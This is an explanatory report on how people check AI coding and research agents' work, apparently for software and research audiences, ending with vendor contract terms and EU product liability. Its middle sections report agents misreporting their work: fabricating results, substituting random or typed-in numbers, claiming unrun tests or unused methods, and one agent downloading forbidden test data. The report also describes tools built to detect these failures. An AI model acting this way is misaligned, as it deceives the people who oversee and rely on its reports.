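*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a university survey of 203 people who use coding agents, found many of the same difficulties. Respondents were recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid research panel. To check an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Only 38% relied on automated tests or CI, and 20% logged or audited what the agent did. About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code. LeadDev's figure was much higher, at 82%, but LeadDev asked about whole organisations and did not ask how careful the reviews were.

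Users who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving the agent's actions. Of those who reviewed most or all code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of secrets, without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference could be due to chance. A diff won't show that a command deleted a database, so the careful reviewers who approved actions this way left some of the agent's work unchecked.

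Wu and colleagues also found that 41% of users often had agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Most of these users probably know they have good reason to check.

### What the logs record

Public repositories show who commented on or approved a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71.08% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI agents, 8.08% only by people, and the rest by both, so a person left a visible review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests.

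LeadDev's 82% could still be right, because public projects differ from companies and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. But the gap shows that "reviewed" on a pull request page often means another model reviewed the change.

When people do review agents' work, they seem to check it before approving it. One analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents received more comments than those from humans, although the agents' requests merged faster. The comment counts are harder to interpret because AI reviewers may have written many of the comments.

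Reviewers may relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, most or all of them from 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

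Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but their inference is weak. They reason that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely.

Under the p × d × L rule, reviewers should inspect less as their agents become more reliable, and better code also gives them less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't distinguish complacency from justified trust.

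An approval record can also omit the reviewer's conditions. At the startup described in *Who Approved This?*, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix.

### Why people miss errors they look for

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent to write the code. In two of the six, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functionality. For the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, this is how far people got:

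| What the participant did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the task required. Most failures came from checks that had little chance of exposing the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In the rule's terms, these users overestimated d. They also underestimated p, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

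Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, though practice may explain some of that gain. The tasks were small and the defects were planted, so these rates don't apply to daily work.

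Programmers are also bad at judging the checks themselves. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and they were about equally confident on both. Someone who reviews an agent's tests instead of its code could therefore miss tests that are wrong.

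Labelling code as AI-generated may not make reviewers check it much more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The experiment didn't measure whether they found more faults.

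### Do better reports help people find errors?

A tool could link each claim in a report to the output behind it, so that clicking on "all 42 tests pass" opens the test run. In the closest experiments, which involved agents that browse the web, such links saved time but did not clearly improve accuracy.

*HANSEL* (2026) describes an interface that shows the pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. In a study with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with the interface and 168 with ordinary source links. Participants caught 19 of 28 wrong answers with the interface and 17 with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the interface, compared with 4.82 with the links.

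*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 12 people. They used an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with screenshots as evidence. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier trial, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

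Both studies were too small to rule out a useful improvement. They also asked everyone to check, whereas many people don't in daily work. Linked evidence could lower c enough to make it worthwhile for users to do checks they would otherwise skip, but neither study could measure that benefit.

Users can check claims about what will appear on screen against screenshots and recordings. The harness has to capture these, because an agent can substitute its own image. They show little about the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the same visible fault could have several causes in the code.

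Smaller changes should be easier to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents said large or multi-file changes were difficult to review, but that figure doesn't measure missed errors.

The evidence on stated uncertainty is mixed. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which displays of uncertainty changed how programmers inspected code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting words the model had considered improbable had no effect. A caveat about a specific gap in testing, such as "I did not test dates below the 13th", at least gives the user something to check.

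More explanation can do harm. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from plain-English explanations, and poor ones left programmers more confident than having no explanation. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased people's workload, because they had to check the AI's explanation as well as read the code.

Examples may help users check code better than explanations do. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers who reviewed AI-proposed tests reported that evaluating the code took less mental effort. A test that pairs 03/04/2026 with the expected answer gives a developer one concrete thing to judge, though Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that some will still approve a wrong answer.

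### When agents write more than anyone can read

What users can check may seem irrelevant if agents produce code faster than people can read it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up, and 67% of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests had grown.

The objection holds for reading every line, but several of the six checks take the same time however long the change is. Trying the customer's date takes a minute whether the agent wrote ten lines or ten thousand. A team with limited time can rank its checks by p × d × L ÷ c, the average saving per minute spent. In the earlier examples, the date check saves about 43 minutes for each minute spent, reading the payment code saves 2.7, and reading the internal tool saves about 0.1. The team should do the first two and skip the third, which takes more time than it saves on average.

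CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, who has a product to sell, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer.

Many teams would struggle to apply it. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production. Without such records, a team can only guess at p. It could estimate p better by closely reviewing a random sample of the changes it would otherwise let through.

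Trying the program also won't reveal every problem. A security flaw may never show in normal use, and 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. Someone still has to read the code where those problems would do serious harm. If nobody has time to do that, the team can have its agents write less code.

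## How are invented results caught in AI-assisted research?

People usually catch invented results by comparing a paper with the code and logs behind it. Reading the paper alone rarely helps, because a made-up number looks the same as a measured one. The checks that researchers have built so far are mostly right when they flag a problem, but there is much less evidence on how many problems they miss.

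### Why research is harder to check than software

The developer of the booking site knows in advance that 03/04/2026 should come out as 3 April, and can write a test that expects it. A researcher who asks an agent whether weather data improve a forecast of bicycle hire doesn't know the answer in advance, because the study is meant to find it. If the agent writes a script that runs without an error and reports that weather data cut the forecast error by 12%, the researcher can't write a test that compares the 12% with a known correct figure.

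The script would also have exited with code 0 if it had filled in missing weather records with random numbers, or trained the old forecast for less time than the new one. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a sound reproduction of a published experiment, and a script can run without errors and still fail all of them. The code must implement the published method, and the data and comparisons must stay close to the original. The experiment must also be able to test the claim with the computing power available, and its results must support the conclusion.

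Invented results are easier to catch in mathematics because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, mathematics has proof checkers. Most experiments have no equivalent, so checking them requires comparing the paper, the code and the logs for inconsistencies.

### Comparing a paper with its code

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, a 2026 workshop paper, had a coding agent make this comparison for 144 AI-written papers. The agent first extracts each numerical result and figure label as a separate claim. It then reads the code and any saved logs, which is enough to settle some claims, and runs the experiments for the rest. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

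| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those the paper names | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does not carry out the procedure in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent could not check the claim | 28.8% for the two together |

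The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2% of claims. In one case, a paper reported that its method succeeded in 85.5% of trials, plus or minus 4.5 points. The script had added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85 instead of counting successful trials.

"Fabrication" here means any mismatch, whatever the cause. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from a wrongly programmed formula or measure, which could be an honest mistake.

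Six AI researchers reviewed the 144 fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications it had missed, but a second run with a different checking agent suggests there were many. Chen and colleagues had first used Claude Code. When they used Codex on the same 30 papers, it flagged 337 claims, and the reviewers confirmed 270 of them as fabricated. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications (142 of 270). The 21.2% also comes from Claude Code, so it may be well below the true rate.

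Some fabrications can be exposed without a new run. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted logs or result files already on disk. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where its own results file recorded 2.2. A simple comparison with the files would catch these, but they make up only about 12% of all the fabrications found. The comparison would not catch the 85.5% success rate, because a script that makes up a number can also write it to the log.

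AI reviewers caught few of the fabrications at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Of the accepted papers with code, 59.3% contained at least one fabrication. The AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims that Chen and colleagues found. When they did raise a concern, it was usually that the paper contradicted itself. Only 4.1% of the reviews that raised a concern mentioned a mismatch with the code.

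### Do current agents still do this?

The overall rate of 21.2% combines systems of very different ages and quality:

| Source of the papers | Year | Claims verified | Claims not checkable | Claims fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
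| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 2026 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

AI Scientist and MLR-Agent ran on long-outdated models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. FARS, the newest system, had fabrications in only 3 of its 30 papers. The accepted conference papers look better than the rejected ones, but the checking agent could not settle more than two-thirds of their claims.

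Current models still often misreport their work on harder tasks. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine frontier agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had not done and numbers that contradicted the records.

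In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these verdicts. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the check, as did six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No paper by the other six agents passed. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, and most failures were not crude inventions. The method in the paper differed from the code in 52% of the checks on that point, but only 1% of the checks for typed-in results found any. Typical failures were a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, and one that claimed ten repeats of an experiment when nine had run.

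The pass rate also depends on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was one of the agents under test. On a sample of 30 papers, it passed 6, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12. Both judges found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so the official ranking does not seem to be explained by GPT-6 Astra favoring its own vendor.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science and found that the main problem was weak experiments, including unfaithful reporting of them. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed all the code the agents had committed and the raw record of model calls in two case studies, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

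The most blatant invention, claiming a calculation that never took place, now seems rare in the best models. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 textbook problems and searched the answers for calculations the models claimed but had not carried out. They confirmed ten cases, eight from ClimateGPT and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, both smaller models. They found none from frontier models, but they searched only the wording of the answers.

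To prevent such cases, Ran and colleagues required each model to write a short program, which the harness ran to get the answer. This guarantees that a calculation took place, but it may not be the one the model describes. One problem specified which published coefficients to use for the spread of a pollution plume. GPT-5.5 used a different set but stated that it had used the required one.

### Real runs that do not test the claim

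An experiment can also run in full view and still be the wrong experiment. Yu and colleagues examined 30 attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers and found at least one failure of this kind in 17:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops early but claims a full test | 16 | It tried one of three required settings |
| It changes the procedure without reporting it | 6 | A pretrained model failed to download, so it trained one from scratch |
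| It replaces the central method | 5 | A text generator did not work, so it looked up exact matches instead |
| The test is too small for the claim | 4 | In small runs, a simple model beat the one that the paper recommends |
| It saves results under the wrong name | 2 | The scores were correct but a checking program could not find them |

The last of these is only a filing error, and the small tests may be honest work with a wrong conclusion. The others are more serious because they can produce a paper that looks complete.

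Limited computing power caused many of the failures. An agent that runs out of memory might shrink its images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64. The program then runs, but on a different task. Yu and colleagues built a system, ABE-Ralph, that sets such details in a contract before the work starts. The contract lists the data, the comparisons, the measures of success and the parts of the method that the code must contain. After a memory error, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at a time, but not to shrink them.

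When the run ends, the system checks the numbers, the structure of the code and the logic of the experiment. The number check first asks whether the new method still beats the old one, if it did so in the original paper. It then compares the reproduced score m with the published score m*:

|m − m*| ÷ |m*| ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance set beforehand. If it is 5%, any result from 76 to 84 would be accepted for a published score of 80. Removing this check lowered the system's average score on the reproduction tasks by only 0.7 points out of 100, while removing the check on logic lowered it by 5.5. A plausible number is weak evidence of a sound experiment because an agent can produce one by taking a shortcut.

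The contract works best when a published paper supplies the details. For the bicycle study, the researcher could fix the data, the old forecast and the amount of training in advance, but would have no m* to compare with the agent's 12%.

### How much logs help

A paper can be flawed even if every statement in it is true. If the agent in the bicycle study tries forty forecasts and reports only the best, the 12% it reports may be calculated correctly, but readers need a record of the other 39 to see that luck could explain the result.

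Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, showed that two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, were prone to choosing experiments by their test scores. Machine-learning researchers normally choose a model by its performance on training and validation data and keep separate test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave five candidate experiments to the part of each system that picks the best one, then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate on the other data had the best test score. After the reversal, the share of trials in which that candidate was chosen rose from 0% to 49% for The AI Scientist v2 and from 1% to 10% for Agent Laboratory.

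They also found undisclosed changes to the data. In one experiment, they had randomly flipped 20% of the test labels, so a valid method should score at most about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of the runs. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could detect four such flaws. For each flaw they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

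| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable or easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results after seeing the test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| **All four** | **51.4%** | **74.0%** |

With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. With logs and code, it did much better, catching 78.3% of flawed projects, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, only about 22% of its flags would be right. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model would probably do better. The researchers planted some of the flaws, and real ones may be harder or easier to find.

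Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave eight human reviewers an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full research log and an AI agent that could search it. The second group found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first. In the second group, 14 of the 33 problems reported matched a planted error, compared with 1 of 21 in the first. The groups were very small, and the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the log and how much from the AI agent.

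How researchers organise a log also matters. In another test, Queen and colleagues altered claims from three research systems and had AI auditors look for the changes. One system's log had a dataset summary that pointed to another file for the true coverage figure, 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed that the altered report gave 58.7% instead.

Queen and colleagues also found a real error in their own project through its log. Their agent had downloaded the test data for a protein benchmark, although they had told it not to. An AI auditor traced the download to a particular round of work. Because the system saved its state after each round, the team could go back to the end of round five, block the download and repeat the later work.

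### Automatic checks before the paper is finished

A harness can run some of these comparisons before it accepts a research report, much as a gate does in software work. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first layer is ordinary scripts, which cost almost nothing to run, and whose second layer is an AI auditor.

The first script keeps a ledger of claims. A claim such as "weather data cut the forecast error" starts as a proposal and counts as supported only if it meets seven conditions:

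1. The log exists, has not changed since the system recorded its hash, and shows that the run finished.
2. The agent ran the planned number of random seeds, which are starting points for the random choices in a program.
3. It did not use the test data to select the result.
4. It made the required comparisons with existing methods.
5. It removed parts of the method in turn to see whether each one matters.
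6. Nobody has changed the wording of the claim since the latest evidence came in.
7. If there were three or more seeds, the logs include a measure of uncertainty.

Conditions 2 to 5 depend largely on what the agent declares, so a false declaration can satisfy them.

A second script checks reported numbers against the logs. It flags any number with three or more decimal places it cannot find there, after allowing for rounding and conversion between fractions and percentages. It also flags a number with the wrong sign, a number missing from the log cited on the same line of the report, and an average and margin of error that never appear together in a log.

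A third script reads the code and looks for six warning signs:

- The program prints a result that someone typed into the code.
- It contains a typed-in list of scores.
- It switches to random or mock data when real data are missing.
- It picks the best model by test score.
- It defines a measure of performance but never calculates it.
- It counts ties in a ranking in the method's favor.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), on AI agents in the earth sciences, reports that when a download failed, agents put random numbers in variables named as if they held model output. Under the random-data rule, the project's checker now stops any run where it finds this pattern, and it has already stopped real runs. A bicycle study with invented weather records would fail the same check.

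Another VeriLoop script looks up references in scholarly databases to catch invented ones. *From FAIR to AWARE* reports a similar problem in one literature review, where 7 of the 21 article identifiers the agent cited had never appeared in its search results.

Scripts like these cannot check whether an experiment makes sense. One agent's code divided the errors from one segment of the data by the size of the whole dataset, which made every reported error measure wrong. The program ran normally, and the wrong numbers in the report matched those in the log. VeriLoop leaves such cases to the AI auditor, which receives the files and a list of defects to look for, but not the agent's summary.

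The developers tested the system on 16 finished projects, seven of them defective. The scripts blocked five of the seven (71.4%), but this overstates how well they work, because the developers had already seen these projects when they finalised the rules and had planted five of the seven defects themselves. Agents had made the other two defects on their own. The scripts missed one of these, the faulty division, and blocked the project containing the other for an unrelated reason. They also blocked two of the nine sound projects, one of them because its report described a result as 1.4598 points "below" another where the log recorded −1.4598.

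An auditor running on Codex did better alone, catching all seven defective projects and approving all nine sound ones. Adding the scripts caught no more defective projects and brought back the two false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend blocking a report when the code shows a warning sign, but sending doubts about numbers to the auditor.

They also tried the scripts on 21 new tasks designed to tempt agents into misconduct. Agents completed 18, and the scripts wrongly flagged only 2 of 289 numbers. But no agent committed misconduct, so the test could not measure how well the scripts detect it. In a third test, on seven published showcase papers from another research system, the scripts could not trace 32 of 184 numbers. The developers confirmed that 25 of these, spread over three papers, were table figures that the logs did not support.

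### Finding the right run

A number can appear in the logs and still be misreported. Suppose the bicycle agent's paper gives 0.184 as the average error over ten runs, but 0.184 is the error from the best single run. A script that only checks whether 0.184 appears in the logs will miss the mistake.

*Into the Unknown* found that unsupported numbers were more often taken from the wrong result than missing from the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked a sample of numbers from 18 submissions by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measure or experiment. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that share at about four in five. A search for the number anywhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported claims.

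They therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in a results file. If C is the set of words in the paper and E the set in the file, the score is

s = (number of words in both C and E) ÷ (√(number of words in C or E) × √(number of words in C)).

The program looks for each reported number in the agent's files and requires a match score of 0.12 to certify it. It also tries ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749. The matching file had 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", and the match scored 0.38. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored only 0.11.

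Human checkers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were also sound, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence of misconduct. An AI model given the same evidence accepted far more of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. Among claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, of which 51 were sound. A journal could accept numbers that pass both checks and have a person check the most important of the rest.

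### What authors disclose

Reviewers can do few of these checks if they receive only the paper. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences mainly judged the final manuscript and only sometimes looked at the code. They recommended that venues require and audit the complete logs and code for any paper that an AI system produced autonomously.

Readers need a study's data and scripts to check its results, even when it discloses the use of AI. *VeriLoop* discloses that AI models were experimental subjects and also helped with the code and the text. Its authors also published the 16 projects, the labels and the checking scripts, which a reader who doubts the result of five out of seven would need.

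Most developers of research agents disclose less than this. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A reviewer of the bicycle study who had only the code could repeat the winning forecast but would not learn about the 39 that lost. According to the survey, the "Robot Scientist" project, which automated yeast experiments two decades ago, recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in machine-readable form.

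Large files are a practical obstacle to checking results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to check all 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, 16 exceeded their 10-gigabyte limit, and 15 more had result files so large that the check ran out of time. A venue could ask for the code, the settings and a short log of every run, including the discarded ones, and let authors keep the large files themselves. Hashes of those files would let reviewers detect later changes.

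## What do contracts and the law say about who bears the loss?

When an agent's faulty code costs a company money, the company usually bears the loss. Agent vendors' standard contracts make users responsible for checking the agent's work, rule out claims for lost sales and cap most other claims. When the code injures someone, European law protects that person regardless of the contracts, but the claim falls first on the company that sold the software. That company will then struggle to recover the money from the agent's vendor.

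### What users agree to

Treude compared 14 documents from nine providers, as they appeared online on 12 February 2026. Across the nine, users receive the rights in the output and responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, assigns its rights in the output to the user and requires the user to evaluate it for accuracy. Replit warns that code from its AI may be wrong or incomplete, and accepts no liability for the code's accuracy. Owning the code lets a company use and sell it, but gives it no claim against the vendor if the code is wrong.

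The customer's duty to check covers an agent's reports on its work as well as its code. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, the customer must decide whether outputs suit its purpose and acknowledges that it should not rely on factual statements in them without checking. "Fixed, all 42 tests pass" is such a statement, so a company that accepted it unchecked would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had promised it was true.

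Some terms also cover an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software, and warn that Actions may not work as the user intended. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do, and for overseeing them in proportion to the task and its possible consequences. That clause doesn't name Codex, though "related agentic features" may include it. The clause that names Codex warns only that its code may be subject to other people's licenses.

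Treude notes that the products rarely remind developers of these duties, so many will have seen them only when they opened an account. The terms also change often. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the Copilot business terms that Treude read now apply only to licenses bought directly from GitHub before 5 March 2026. GitHub also revised its general terms from 24 April (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Under the revised terms, GitHub still provides output "as-is", and the user is still responsible for reviewing, testing and validating it before use.

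### Disclaimers and caps

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what someone supplies. The law often holds sellers to promises the contract doesn't mention, such as that a product is fit for its purpose. A disclaimer removes those promises as far as the law allows. Anthropic's commercial terms provide outputs "as is" and disclaim any promise that they are accurate, complete or error-free, so a wrong date on the booking site is not, by itself, a breach of the contract.

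If a customer does establish a breach, two further clauses limit the claim. One excludes whole types of loss, usually including lost profits. The other caps the total the vendor will pay for everything else:

| Terms | Most the vendor pays | Lost profits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumers in the United States | The greater of six months' payments and $100 | Excluded |
| Anthropic, consumers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | The greater of six months' payments and €100, or £100 in the UK | Excluded |
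| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | Excluded |
| OpenAI, consumers outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | The greater of 12 months' payments and $100 | Excluded |
| OpenAI, businesses (version of May 2025, since replaced) | 12 months' payments | Excluded, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| GitHub, general terms | No figure in the liability clause | Excluded |

For an American who pays Anthropic $20 a month, the cap is $120, the total paid over six months. For someone on the free plan, it is $100. Anthropic's American consumer terms also exclude direct damages altogether where the law permits, so these caps matter only where that exclusion doesn't hold. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) exclude only indirect losses and similar categories, which leaves more room for a claim up to OpenAI's cap.

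The exclusion matters more than the cap to a business that mainly loses sales. Raising the cap from $100 to $1 million would not help the business recover lost profits, because the contract excludes them. Anthropic's commercial terms also exclude lost revenue, lost data and the cost of buying substitute goods or services.

Business customers get a few stronger promises. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will substantially match its documentation. A customer could use that promise if, for example, the documentation described a safeguard that the product lacked. It would help much less with a single wrong fix, because OpenAI disclaims any guarantee of accurate output in the same agreement. Large customers may also have negotiated their own terms, and a customer's order form takes priority over the agreement's standard text.

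### Which terms apply

A company's protection can depend as much on the developer's plan as on the company's size. Anthropic's consumer terms apply to Claude Code used through a Free, Pro or Max plan. Its commercial terms cover use through an API key, which lets a program call the model directly, and other business offerings. An employee who fixes company code on a personal plan may therefore leave the company without the protections it has bought elsewhere.

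The mismatch is sharper in Europe. Anthropic's consumer terms for the UK, the EEA and Switzerland forbid any commercial or business use and exclude liability for lost business. A British freelancer who uses a Pro plan to repair a client's booking site would be breaking those terms and have no claim under them for lost work if the agent's fix failed.

Those European terms are more generous to people using the tool privately. They preserve consumers' legal rights to a service of satisfactory quality, although the UK version limits this to paid subscriptions. They also don't exclude liability for fraud, or for death or personal injury caused by Anthropic's negligence. The American version has a shorter notice that local law may override some of its limits.

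### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages when a third party makes a claim. In these contracts, each side indemnifies the other, but against different risks.

Vendors' promises to customers mainly cover intellectual property claims. Anthropic will defend a paying business customer if a third party alleges that the customer's authorised use of the service, or its output, violates that party's intellectual property. OpenAI makes a similar promise to its API and Enterprise customers. This risk comes from how vendors train their models, since an agent may reproduce code that belongs to someone else. The 2022 lawsuit by programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot concerned this kind of risk.

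The promise doesn't cover losses from a faulty date fix. The company's own lost sales aren't a third party's claim. A guest who sues over a wrong booking is a third party, but isn't accusing the company of copying anything.

Even for copying, the exceptions could matter a lot in software. Anthropic's promise doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes to the output, or from combining it with technology that Anthropic didn't provide. Developers routinely edit agents' code and combine it with their own. OpenAI has similar exceptions, and another for customers who switched off or ignored its filtering and safety features. It also excludes beta services from its indemnities. GitHub, by contrast, extended its indemnity to preview features in *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025), but only for customers on business agreements.

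The user's promise to the vendor can be much broader. Anthropic's American consumer terms require users to cover claims arising from any product they develop with the service. GitHub's terms do the same for output that users build into their products. According to Treude, JetBrains requires users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. If a guest of the booking site sued both the developer and the vendor, terms like these could require the developer to pay for the vendor's defense as well.

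Business customers sometimes agree to indemnify the vendor for less than individual users do. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer covers claims about the data it supplied or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, so an ordinary faulty fix might not trigger that indemnity. The cap on liability in those terms doesn't apply to indemnities in either direction, so a customer that does owe one could face a bill far above its yearly fees. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use*, by contrast, only businesses and organisations have to indemnify the company.

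### What the EU's product liability rules cover

Contracts bind only those who agree to them. A person injured by an app has usually made no agreement with the company whose agent wrote part of it. In the European Union, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to escape product liability to that person.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It has been in force since December 2024, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the old rules, though one that is substantially modified later can count as new. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

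The EU's reformed Product Liability Directive covers programs that customers install and those they use online. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such code into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

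Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive gives the right to compensation to natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. They need not have bought the product, so an injured bystander can claim too. It also limits which losses count:

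| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A person's injury or death, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's home or belongings | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destruction of family photographs on a home computer | Yes |
| Destruction of a company's customer database | No |
| A company's lost sales | No |
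| A guest's wasted hotel payment | No, though contract or consumer law may help |

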